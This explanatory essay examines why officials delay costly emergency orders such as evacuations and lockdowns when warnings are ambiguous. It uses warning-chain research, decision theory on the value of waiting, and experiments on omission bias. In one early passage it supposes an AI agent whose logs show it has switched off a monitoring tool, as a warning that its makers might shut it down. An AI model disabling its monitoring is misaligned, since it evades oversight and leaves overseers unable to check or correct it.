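# Why decision-makers delay costly emergency orders when warnings are ambiguous

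## What it means to delay an emergency order

An emergency order is a decision by someone with authority to take a costly protective action against a disaster that may not happen. For example, a governor orders people to leave a coast before a hurricane. The operators of a damaged nuclear reactor release some radioactive steam into the air so that rising pressure doesn't burst the shell that holds in the rest. A government locks down a country to slow an epidemic, or a company shuts off an AI system it no longer trusts. Decision-makers often give such orders late, sometimes too late to prevent the harm.

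An emergency order does harm that is certain, visible and immediate. An evacuation closes businesses and empties hospitals, and moving frail patients can kill some of them. The harm from not acting is uncertain. There may be none, or it may be far greater than the harm from the order. The decision also has a time limit, because an evacuation that starts when water is already in the streets protects few people.

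The choice is hard because the warning is usually ambiguous, meaning that it is a sign of danger but also has a plausible harmless explanation. Dams produce many such warnings. In *Emergency Management Insights from Dam Failures and Incidents*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts slides, seeps, cracks and sinkholes among the "incidents" at dams. Every failure starts as an incident, but some incidents resolve on their own, so an official who hears of a new seep does not know whether it will lead to a failure.

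In a hypothetical case, a town of 4,000 people lies below a dam. At 1 a.m. a sensor in the dam wall registers a rise in water pressure, which could mean the wall is failing. The sensor has malfunctioned twice this year. If the wall is failing, the flood will reach the town at 7 a.m. Evacuating everyone takes three hours, so the mayor, who alone can order an evacuation, has until 4 a.m. to do so.

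If the mayor orders the town out at 2 a.m. and the dam holds, the order is a false alarm, which is an order or warning followed by no disaster. If the dam breaks and the mayor has not given an order in time, that is a miss. Lead time is the time between an order and the arrival of the danger, and it must be long enough to carry out the order. Suppose the town needs three hours to evacuate and the water would arrive at 7 a.m. An order at 2 a.m. gives five hours of lead time, which is enough. An order at 5 a.m. gives two hours, so it is also a miss, because part of the town is still on the road when the water arrives.

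An engineer could drive up to the dam, inspect it and report back by 3 a.m. Waiting for that report would use up two of the three hours to spare, but may save the town an unnecessary overnight evacuation. Whether the mayor should order the evacuation before the report arrives depends partly on the action threshold, the probability of disaster above which giving the order is better than not giving it.

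People now ask the same question about AI systems. Companies increasingly use these systems as agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision and with access to real software, accounts and networks, so a fault can do damage before anyone has looked at it. The warning might be a log entry showing that a system has switched off a monitoring tool. That could be the start of something dangerous, or the result of a badly worded instruction or a bug in a test. But shutting the system off would certainly and immediately stop the work of every customer who relies on it. In 2025 and 2026 several AI companies had to decide whether to stop their own models.

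### Five stages of delay

Several people have to do different things between the detection of a hazard and the end of an evacuation, and any of them can be slow. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies and described a warning as a chain that runs from the people who monitor a hazard, through the officials who manage emergencies, to the public. Their chain has more stages than most purposes require, and five are enough to identify where delays occur.

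| Stage | What has to happen | How this stage alone could doom the town |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody sees the sign | The reading sits on an unwatched screen until 5 a.m. |
| Interpreting | Somebody works out what the sign means | The night technician takes it for another malfunction until 5 a.m. |
| Escalation | The warning reaches someone with the authority to act on it | The technician understands the danger but cannot reach the mayor until 5 a.m. |
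| Authorising | That person decides to give the order | The mayor has all the facts at 2 a.m. and puts off deciding until 5 a.m. |
| Carrying out | The order reaches people and they act on it | The mayor gives the order at 2 a.m., the sirens fail, and police are still knocking on doors when the flood arrives |

The authorising row is the only one in which someone with the power to give the order held it back. A newspaper could still describe all five nights the same way, saying that officials delayed and the town got its warning too late.

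Laurel Run Dam in Pennsylvania failed at about 2:35 one morning in 1977, after a flash flood overtopped it. Nobody was at the dam to watch it, according to *Avoiding Disaster*, and the National Weather Service issued its first flash flood warning five minutes after the failure. The delay came at the noticing stage, so a braver official would not have shortened it.

Ambiguity does the most harm when people have to interpret warning signs. Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, rank the signs of trouble at a dam. New seepage calls for investigation. If the seepage turns cloudy or starts to flow faster, the dam may or may not breach. A rapidly growing sinkhole means a breach is very likely. Someone has to tell these signs apart, possibly at night and in heavy rain, and may lack a crucial fact. Before the flood in Rapid City, South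 Dakota, Mileti and Sorensen report, observers detected the heavy rain and the rising creek but did not know that a natural dam had given way in a canyon upstream. As a result, they misjudged the size of the flood, and the warnings went out late.

The US Army Corps of Engineers models escalation separately when it estimates deaths from floods. Its *Midland Dams* study defines the "hazard communication delay" as the time between when someone identifies the hazard and when the party responsible for evacuations learns of it. Sometimes the message arrives on time, but the recipient can't understand it. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, company officials did not describe the accident in terms that local officials could use, which delayed the evacuation.

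Authorising begins once the person in charge has received the warning. Mileti and Sorensen found that officials at this point fear embarrassment, public panic and needless economic disruption. In Crescent City, California, in 1965, local officials facing a possible tsunami worried about what the public would do to them if they called another evacuation and no wave came. Mileti and Sorensen's review also gives legitimate reasons to wait, since more information may arrive and people may ignore a warning about a threat that is not yet close. So even the time an official spends deciding reflects both reluctance and judgement, and its length does not show how much is due to each.

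Even an official who decides instantly needs hours of lead time to carry out an emergency order. Sorensen and Mileti (1988) found in *Warning and evacuation* that warning a population usually takes about three to four hours. People who hear the warning then look for confirmation and pack before they leave.

Fear of being wrong also affects people below the decision-maker. Mileti and Sorensen note that scientists and technicians have also held back from informing emergency managers because the disaster might not happen. Their caution seems similar to that of an official who delays an order, but a technician who keeps quiet has not declined to give an order, because technicians have no authority to give one. The remedy is also different, since pressing a mayor to be bolder does not help if the warning was never passed on.

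### One word for five problems

Official writing on emergencies often doesn't separate the stages. FEMA's *alert - warning* page on chemical incidents warns that "delayed decisions" lead to more casualties, but it attributes the delays largely to missing or wrong information, or to people not understanding the information they have. Those are mostly failures of interpretation and escalation. Specialists also define delay differently. In the 2015 guide by Mileti and Sorensen, warning delay can start when someone first detects the threat, and it ends when an emergency manager issues the first alert. Sorensen (2015), in *Modeling Emergency Warning Systems for Disaster Reduction*, measures it only from when officials hear of the threat to when they decide. The same emergency could therefore have a delay of 90 minutes under the first definition and 20 minutes under the second.

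The best evidence on which stage causes the most trouble is old and rather rough. In *Decision-making uncertainties in emergency warning system organizations*, Sorensen and Mileti (1987) reviewed 39 historical accounts of warnings and sorted the uncertainties that organisations had faced into 19 categories. The primary problems were recognising the hazard and physically getting word to the next person in the chain, though officials also worried about the effects of a warning. This suggests that the early stages cause the most trouble, but a review of written accounts probably undercounts officials' private reluctance, which may go unrecorded, unlike a broken telephone line.

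For *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents*, Bernfeld (2020) interviewed 15 American emergency managers about what delays or prevents an alert in a fast-moving emergency. They named about three dozen factors. A few concern the decision itself, such as differing tolerance for risk or the lack of an agreed threshold. Most are practical problems, such as a lack of software training, a manager being asleep, a failed login, a network outage, or the need for several people to approve the text. The managers also said that an alert can lead to career damage, public anger and death threats, which Bernfeld treats as risks officials must weigh before sending one. The sample was small and came mainly from personal contacts. The interviews cannot show how often each factor matters, but they do show that many things can hold up an alert even when nobody is reluctant to send it.

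### How long officials take

Few researchers have timed the separate stages. Investigators of dam failures tend to study the dam rather than the emergency response. After Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, several forensic studies looked for the cause but, according to *The Teton Dam Failure*, gave the warning and evacuation only cursory treatment.

*Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018) provides the most careful timings. It covers the 2017 emergency at Oroville Dam in California, when three counties evacuated. Sorensen and Mileti interviewed the responsible officials and split the time into two parts, from hearing of the threat to deciding, and from deciding to sending the first message. Earlier studies did not separate the two, so an older figure might cover only the decision or both parts.

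| County | Position | Minutes to decide | Minutes to send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | Next to the dam | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Yuba | Downstream | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Sutter | Downstream | 50 | 13 | 63 |

In two of the three counties, sending the message took longer than deciding to send it. Butte had no prepared text, and Sorensen and Mileti estimate that writing one probably added 15 to 20 minutes. In Yuba, the warning system malfunctioned. Butte's sheriff learned of the danger at around 3:30 p.m., but geologists at the dam had begun to worry at about 2 p.m. Counted from then, it took roughly 140 minutes to warn the public, of which the decision took 20.

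The downstream counties took more than twice as long to decide, but they also had more time because the water would have reached them later. Their longer decision times are therefore not necessarily a sign of dithering. The times are best estimates for three counties in one event, and Sorensen and Mileti say that they do not measure how well the organisations performed.

Hurricanes give officials more time to decide, because forecasters can see them coming for days. Lehman, Lindell and colleagues (2020), in *Community Response to Hurricane Threat*, compared the timing of local evacuation warnings with that of the National Hurricane Center's announcements. The local warnings were spread over 85 hours, though the great majority fell within a 40-hour window. Nearly 30 percent of the jurisdictions warned their residents before the Center issued a hurricane warning, and only 5 percent waited more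 than 25 hours after it. An hour's delay matters little on that scale, but below a failing dam it can take up the entire lead time.

### Hindsight bias

Most of what is known about late orders comes from inquiries that began after a disaster, and hindsight bias distorts it. This bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about an obscure historical conflict and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, even when asked to answer as if they did not know.

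Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied the idea to floods in a 1995 experiment. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and three quarters of them judged the flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others saw parallel evidence in a trial held after the flood had happened, and a majority of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

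An inquiry into the invented town would face the same difficulty. Once the dam has broken, the 1 a.m. reading looks like a clear warning, and citing the sensor's two earlier malfunctions seems like making excuses. A fair inquiry would have to establish what the mayor knew at each hour and which of the five stages took up the time.

Even then, a late order does not by itself prove that the decision was bad. Suppose that only one in fifty such readings means the wall is failing. A mayor who waits until 3 a.m. for the engineer's report spares the town forty-nine useless evacuations, and on the remaining night still has an hour to spare. Now suppose that on that night the wall gives way faster than anyone had reason to expect, and the flood arrives at 5 a.m. The order comes too late and people die, but the mayor made the same choice, on the same evidence, as on the other forty-nine nights. Good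 luck can mislead an inquiry just as badly, or mean that no inquiry is held, because a mayor who ignored every reading would also escape blame on forty-nine nights out of fifty.

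## When waiting is the right decision

A good decision can lead to a late order, so anyone judging a late order has to distinguish justified waiting from harmful delay. Decision theory offers a way to do this, starting with a rule for choices that can't be postponed and then adding the option of waiting for better information.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists call the simplest version the cost-loss model. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain it with the organiser of an event who must decide whether to cancel because of the weather. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather turns out to be. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the organiser should cancel when pL is greater than C, which is the same as

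p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. For the town below the dam, C is the harm an evacuation does, and L is the harm it would prevent if the dam broke. L excludes damage to the houses, because the flood would wreck them whether or not anyone was in them.

Suppose an evacuation causes 1 unit of harm (C = 1) and prevents 20 units if the dam is failing (L = 20). The threshold is then 5 percent. If the chance that the dam is failing is 10 percent, evacuating causes 1 unit of harm and ignoring the warning causes 2 on average, so the mayor should order people out. Nine in ten such orders will be false alarms. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a decision-maker who gets every decision right will still give many orders that turn out to be unnecessary.

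### Adding the option to wait

The cost-loss rule compares acting now with never acting. Suppose instead that the mayor can wait for one period, learn for certain whether the dam is failing, and order an evacuation only if it is. If the dam is failing, some people who could have escaped before the wait no longer can. Let d be the share of the avoidable loss that waiting makes unavoidable.

If the dam is failing, the town pays C for the evacuation and dL for the delay. If the dam is sound, the town pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs p(C + dL) on average, while ordering the evacuation now costs C. Waiting is better when

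p(C + dL) < C

With C = 1, L = 20 and p = 0.1, the left side is 0.1 + 2d, which is less than 1 when d is below 0.45. The mayor therefore does better to wait if waiting would forfeit less than 45 percent of what the evacuation could save, even though the mayor should act at once by the simple rule. If waiting would forfeit 10 percent, it costs 0.3 on average, compared with 1 for acting now. The difference, 0.7, is the value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by postponing an order until better information arrives.

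This condition is equivalent to pdL < (1 − p)C. The left side is the average damage from delay, and the right side is the average saving from avoiding unnecessary evacuations. As disaster becomes more likely, the damage grows and the saving shrinks, so the case for waiting weakens quickly.

| Probability of disaster | Waiting is better if it forfeits less than |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent of the avoidable loss |
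| 10 percent | 45 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.6 percent |

The mayor in the invented town has until 4 a.m. to give the order, and the engineer will report at 3 a.m., so waiting for the report loses nothing if the flood arrives when expected. The only risk is that the wall fails sooner. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an order at 3 a.m. would come too late to save anyone, d is 0.1, and at a 10 percent probability of failure the mayor should still wait. This reasoning does not justify waiting until 5 a.m. for a second engineer, because by then part of the town can no longer get out.

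### When the new information is imperfect

In practice, new information seldom removes all the uncertainty. Suppose the engineer never condemns a sound wall but overlooks one failing wall in five. With a 10 percent chance of failure, there is an 8 percent chance that the engineer finds the fault and the mayor orders an evacuation, and a 2 percent chance that the wall fails after a reassuring report. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 20, or 0.48, even if no lead time is lost. That is still less than the cost of 1 for acting at once, but waiting is now worthwhile only if the delay makes less than about 32 percent of the avoidable loss unavoidable, compared with 45 percent if the engineer made no mistakes.

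If the engineer instead overlooks half of all failing walls, the chance of failure after a reassuring report is still 5.3 percent, above the 5 percent threshold. The mayor should therefore order an evacuation whatever the engineer finds, and waiting for the report is a mistake even if the delay does almost no harm. Information has value only if some possible result would change the decision. An official who asks for one more report can apply this test by trying to name a finding that would lead to a different choice.

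Jewson and colleagues treat a more general case in which acting also becomes more expensive with time. In their example, an organiser can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday or at a higher price on Friday, when a better forecast will be available. To decide on Thursday, the organiser reasons backwards, first working out which Friday forecasts would justify cancelling, using the cost-loss rule with Friday's price. The organiser also needs the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel, and the chance of bad weather if it is not. Together these give the average cost of waiting, which the organiser compares with the cost of cancelling on Thursday.

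The organiser therefore needs to know how much forecasts tend to change in a day, as well as Thursday's forecast. When Jewson and colleagues tried the method on real temperature forecasts, it led to better decisions overall than three simpler approaches, although the best of the three beat it for some combinations of costs.

### When to stop gathering evidence

One more check can be worth waiting for, and so can the one after it, so an official needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out such a rule during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the problem came from the US Navy, which compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that this was wasteful because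 an experienced officer could often see long before the end that one design was better. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald.

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a way to decide when to stop observing, written for a general scientific audience. After every observation, the tester accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or observes again. The tester tracks how much more probable the observations are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. A mayor watching a dam would order the evacuation at the upper limit, call off the alert at the lower one, and keep watching in between. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

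The limits should be closer together when each observation brings a larger loss. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* gives an example in which a wrong decision in either direction brings a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25. The best policy is to keep observing while the probability of the second hypothesis is between about 26 and 79 percent. In 500 simulated runs, the decision-maker stopped after an average of 2.8 observations and was right 80 percent of the time. If the loss per observation doubles, the best policy is to decide sooner, even though more decisions will be wrong. If it is 12.5 or more, the decision-maker should choose on the evidence already available. An official who insists on near-certainty, however large the losses from waiting, is therefore making a mistake.

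In Wald's problem, each observation adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the limits stay fixed. In an emergency, the loss from waiting changes with time. Below the dam, it is small until 4 a.m. and large afterwards. As the deadline approaches, fewer observations remain, so the two limits move closer together and become the single threshold C/L at the deadline. A mayor who puts the chance of failure at 10 percent may therefore be right to wait at 2 a.m. and wrong to wait at 4 a.m., even if no new information has arrived.

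### What waiting is worth in a hurricane

Hurricanes suit this kind of analysis because forecasts arrive on a schedule and become more accurate as the storm approaches. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr replaced the usual choice between protecting and not protecting with a choice, repeated every six hours, between protecting and waiting. They divided the Atlantic into one-degree squares of latitude and longitude, and used records of past storms to calculate where a storm in each square was likely to go next. They could then reason backwards from the storm's arrival, as the event organiser does from Friday to Thursday. In their version of the rule, the decision-maker prepares only if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting.

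Regnier and Harr (2006) applied the approach to Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, in *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall*. It cut expected costs by up to 8 percent compared with reapplying the simple rule at each forecast. This modest gain varies with each decision-maker's options and costs.

Officials in cities that take longer to evacuate have to decide on less certain forecasts, because a storm three days away could still end up in more places than a storm two days away. Eva Regnier's 2008 paper *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* used a model of storm movement based on past tracks to estimate how many evacuations would be false alarms. If officials will accept no more than a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, then with typical evacuation times at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be false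 alarms, and in some places more than 90 percent. Because they must decide earlier, officials in a city that takes 72 hours to clear will order more unnecessary evacuations than officials in a city that takes 48, even if they are equally cautious and skilled.

Regnier estimated that cutting the lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) repeated the analysis with forecasts from 2014 to 2018. For officials in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours, every six hours off the lead time could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent. More buses or better traffic plans would move people faster and so let officials wait for a better forecast.

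The 2008 percentages are probably too high for today's storms, since forecasts have improved. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) estimates that improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes that reach the United States by 19 percent. But a three-day forecast is still less certain than a two-day forecast, so cities that need longer to evacuate have to accept more false alarms.

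Waiting is harder to justify when acting early causes little disruption. Anand (2025), in *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?*, compared American winter weather advisories with records of vehicle crashes. Earlier advisories reduced crashes even when they were less accurate than later ones, and the benefit of additional lead time did not diminish. An advisory does not require hospitals to evacuate, so forecasters have much less to gain by waiting until they are sure.

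### When the danger doubles

A city that needs 48 hours to evacuate loses nothing by waiting while the storm is still 72 hours away. In an epidemic, such as the one the British government faced in March 2020, any delay lets cases grow. If cases double every 3.5 days, they quadruple in a week, so delaying an order by a week can mean issuing it at 4,000 cases instead of 1,000.

In the worked example, suppose that a lockdown today would prevent 20 units of harm and leave 1, and that the remaining harm is proportional to the number of cases when the lockdown begins. After a week's delay, cases would have quadrupled and the remaining harm would be 4 units, so the lockdown would prevent 17 units instead of 20.

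| Days of delay | Cases multiply by | Share of the avoidable loss forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 5 percent |
| 7 | 4 | 15 percent |
| 10.5 | 8 | 35 percent |
| 14 | 16 | 75 percent |

If the chance that the disease is as dangerous as feared is 10 percent, the government should wait for decisive evidence as long as the delay gives up the chance to prevent no more than 45 percent of the avoidable loss. A week's wait is worth it, because it gives up only 15 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the limit is 5 percent, which half a week's wait reaches. Waiting can therefore be right even when cases grow exponentially, but the loss from waiting so far is a bad guide to the loss from waiting longer, since a second week gives up another 60 percent.

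In a real epidemic the doubling slows, because people begin to avoid one another without an order and the disease eventually runs short of people to infect. But the calculation also leaves out two effects that make delay more harmful. First, case counts lag behind infections, so if the lag is a week, a minister who reads of 1,000 cases is dealing with about 4,000. Second, waiting may raise C as well as forfeiting part of L, because a late lockdown may have to last longer. If a lockdown halves cases every week, one that starts with four times as many cases needs two extra weeks to reach the same level.

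### Unknown probabilities and partial measures

All these calculations need a value for p, and often nobody has a good one. Jewson and colleagues assume that the forecaster's probabilities are reliable, meaning that bad weather follows on about 10 percent of the days when the forecast gives it a 10 percent chance. Weather forecasters can check this against thousands of past days, but there is no such record for a new virus or a dam that has never failed.

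The rule can still help, because the decision-maker needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 5 percent and the experts' estimates run from 10 to 40 percent, their disagreement does not affect a decision that cannot be postponed. If the estimates run from 1 to 20 percent, the disagreement matters, and the decision-maker cannot resolve it by arithmetic.

C and L are uncertain too. *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) found little existing evidence on what evacuations cost the people who leave, and estimated those costs from millions of records of mobile phone movements. Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a study, led by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson, that counted injuries, evacuation costs and lost public trust as well as property damage. Each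 addition can move the threshold, and people can reasonably disagree about what to include.

Even a correct threshold for acting can look wrong for years. *Playing the long game* points out that when people act on seasonal forecasts, bad luck in the first few can make a sound system more expensive than having no system. If a mayor orders an evacuation each time the chance of disaster is 10 percent, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first ten orders will all be false alarms. Voters would then find it hard to tell whether the mayor was following a sound rule or panicking.

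In the models, an order is also all or nothing, but officials can often act in steps. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* compares acting in one stage with acting in two, because officials often have to choose between a strong measure based on a poor forecast and a weaker measure based on a better one. Each step has a different cost and prevents a different share of the loss, so each has its own threshold. At 1 a.m. the mayor could wake the police, open a shelter and draft the text of the alert. Because these steps cost little, they would be worthwhile at a probability far below 5 percent. If they shortened the evacuation from three hours to two, they would also move the deadline from 4 a.m. to 5 a.m., giving the mayor another hour to learn about the wall.

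### Private and social thresholds

So far the mayor has weighed all of the town's losses equally. But officials also have careers, and a decision can hurt the person who makes it more or less than it hurts everyone else. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models this as a game between an authority and a person who may have to evacuate. The two can value the same death or lost day of work differently, and the authority orders an evacuation only when the probability of danger passes a threshold that depends on the authority's own losses.

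Suppose the public blames the mayor fully for a false alarm but only a quarter as much as it should for a miss, perhaps because people see the flood as an act of nature. For the mayor, C is still 1 but L falls from 20 to 5, so the mayor's threshold for evacuating is 20 percent, while the town's is 5 percent. When the chance of failure is between 5 and 20 percent, an evacuation would benefit the town but leave the mayor worse off. Finding out whether officials really face such lopsided blame would require checking the records of disasters and elections.

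Lopsided blame also causes delay when the mayor agrees that the town may have to leave. A 30 percent chance of failure is above both the town's threshold and the mayor's, so evacuating is better than doing nothing for both. But waiting for certainty is worthwhile for the town only if it gives up less than about 12 percent of what evacuating now could save, while the mayor's limit is 47 percent. A mayor can therefore wait for a report, even if the delay loses a third of those savings, and truthfully call the decision prudent by the mayor's own reckoning.

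Officials can also order evacuations too readily, and will do so if they expect blame for deaths but not for closed businesses. *Trade-offs in a Tempest*, a study of hurricane evacuation decisions, starts from the observation that groups with a stake in a decision often control resources the decision-maker needs, and that these groups can want different things. Whether an official becomes more or less willing to order an evacuation would then depend on whose support the official needs most.

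Some evidence suggests that American officials order too many hurricane evacuations. Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, compared evacuated counties with similarly affected counties that did not evacuate. The evacuated counties had fewer deaths, but also lower incomes, fewer jobs and fewer businesses into the second year after the storm. Of the orders issued from 2016 to 2022, 64 percent were worth giving if only the avoided deaths are counted, but only about a quarter were if the lasting economic costs are included. The largest orders still did far more good than harm. The result depends on the monetary value placed on a life, and it does not explain why officials gave the orders. They may have feared blame for failing to evacuate before a deadly storm, or they may not have counted economic damage that lasted more than a year.

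## Experiments on choosing between action and inaction

The cost-loss rule treats a death caused by an evacuation and a death caused by a flood as equally bad, but many people do not. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. An official with this bias could give an order too late even if the decision posed no risk to their career. The bias is hard to identify in real emergencies because an official who waits may have good reasons. In an experiment, psychologists can keep the harm the same and change only whether it results from an action.

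### Vaccines that kill fewer children than the disease

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published one of the best-known tests in 1990. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes how participants imagined that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants then stated the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept 9 in 10,000, but most answers were well below that. The reluctant participants accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some accepted no risk.

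On average, then, these participants treated a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from the flu. If the mayor of the invented town felt the same way about evacuations, C would count as 2 units instead of 1, and the action threshold would rise from 5 to 10 percent. The mayor would also be too willing to wait for certainty. At a 10 percent chance of failure, the mayor would wait if waiting forfeited less than 90 percent of the avoidable loss, while the town's limit is 45 percent.

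The reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the children killed by the vaccine would be the same ones who would otherwise have died of flu. Part of the objection therefore seems to be that acting moves the harm to different people. Emergency orders often do this; for example, an evacuation can kill a hospital patient who would have survived the flood on an upper floor. Baron and Ritov mention an old argument that seeding hurricanes (treating their clouds to weaken them) would be wrong even if it reduced the total harm, because the altered storm would hurt different people and the decision-makers would be responsible for that harm.

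Missing information made people even more reluctant to act. In one version of the 1990 study, the vaccine was dangerous only to children in a particular risk group, and no test could show who belonged to it. The overall chance of death was unchanged, yet participants were less willing to vaccinate. They held back because they knew a relevant fact existed, even though nobody could find it out. A mayor who delays an evacuation because the engineers "don't yet know" the cause of a leak may be doing the same thing, if no engineer could find the cause before the deadline.

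### Harm by act and by omission

Vaccine questions are an awkward test of a general bias because people have opinions about vaccines. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used everyday stories instead. In one, a club tennis player called John is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final, and knows that an ingredient in the house salad dressing will make Lendl ill. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others he says nothing when Lendl orders it himself. John has the same aim in every ending, but Lendl still wins in half of them.

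Of 57 students, 65 percent rated John's silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. The figure was 68 percent for a story about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Among students who made the distinction, the typical gap was 25 points on a 100-point scale.

The students may have assumed that a person who acts wants the harm more. To test this, Spranca and colleagues gave 36 students a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Thirty-three of them agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still rated the recommendation as worse, a much smaller share than before, and none rated the silence as worse.

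Of the 26 students who showed the bias in the first tennis experiment and explained themselves clearly, 22 justified their ratings by saying that John had done more to cause the illness by speaking than by staying silent. When Lendl chooses the dressing himself, people can hold him responsible instead. Similarly, people can blame a drowning on the rain or the dam's builders, but when a patient dies in an ambulance during an evacuation, the evacuation order is the obvious cause.

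The experiment closest to an emergency order concerned a medical treatment. Forty-eight participants imagined that an infection had a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but had a 15 percent chance of causing brain damage itself. Other cases swapped the two figures. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100, once as a physician, once as the patient and once as a public health official deciding for many patients. Across all cases, doing nothing scored 16 points higher than treating. The gap was 23 points when participants answered as the official and 11 when they answered as the physician, though this difference could be due to chance.

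However, the bias seldom changed anyone's preference. Participants preferred doing nothing in 19 of 144 comparisons where treatment was safer, and preferred treatment in 3 of 144 where doing nothing was safer. One participant who favoured inaction conceded that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". If officials resemble these participants, most would still give an order when the case for it was clear, and the bias would matter mainly when the probability of disaster was close to the threshold.

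### The dispute over the vaccine result

In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) doubted that the vaccine studies had found a general reluctance to act. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Omission bias predicts that most people would refuse, but a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. In two further experiments, they identified problems with the earlier questions that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccination.

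People find it hard to state the maximum death rate they would accept from a vaccine. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise the critics' view that asking people to choose between vaccinating and not vaccinating would measure their preferences more accurately. Some people may also refuse on principle to accept any risk of killing a child, so their answers would be a poor guide to how they weigh ordinary risks.

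Connolly and Reb thought that expected regret explained the choices better. Participants who expected to feel worse if the vaccine harmed the child leaned against it, while those who expected to feel worse if they refused it and the child fell ill leaned towards it. Few participants mentioned action or inaction as such when they explained their choices.

Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, which reported new data that showed omission bias, using methods chosen to meet the objections. They also tested Prentice and Koehler's suggestion, in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, that people may really be favouring whatever is normal, which is often to do nothing. They found such a preference, but it was too small to explain the omission bias. They accepted that some people have the opposite bias and prefer to act. They also concluded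 that whether a person caused the harm directly or indirectly mattered much more than whether the person had acted.

Finally, they argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it. This applies with some force to emergency orders because a town has only one mayor. If that mayor has the bias, it doesn't help that the average resident would have decided well.

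Connolly and Reb also questioned whether a reluctance to act, if it existed, would be a mistake. Some philosophers hold that killing someone really is worse than letting someone die. Spranca and colleagues avoid settling this by defining a bias as a way of thinking that stops people from achieving their own goals. By that definition, a parent who believes causing a death is a special wrong might not be biased in refusing a vaccine. An official whose stated goal is to keep deaths as low as possible is harder to excuse.

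Some evidence comes from real parents. Baron and Ritov cite a survey by Asch and colleagues in which mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist a whooping cough vaccine. In *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, even among those who valued it. These are correlations, though, and parents who already distrust a vaccine may give answers that look biased for that reason.

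### Replications and a meta-analysis

In the original tennis experiment, every student read all the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison and colleagues repeated it with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom read only one ending of a story. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Participants again judged harm by action as more immoral than harm by omission. The gap between the two groups was moderate, at 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a gap of 0.45, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the action would give the harsher judgment about 62 times in 100.

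Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

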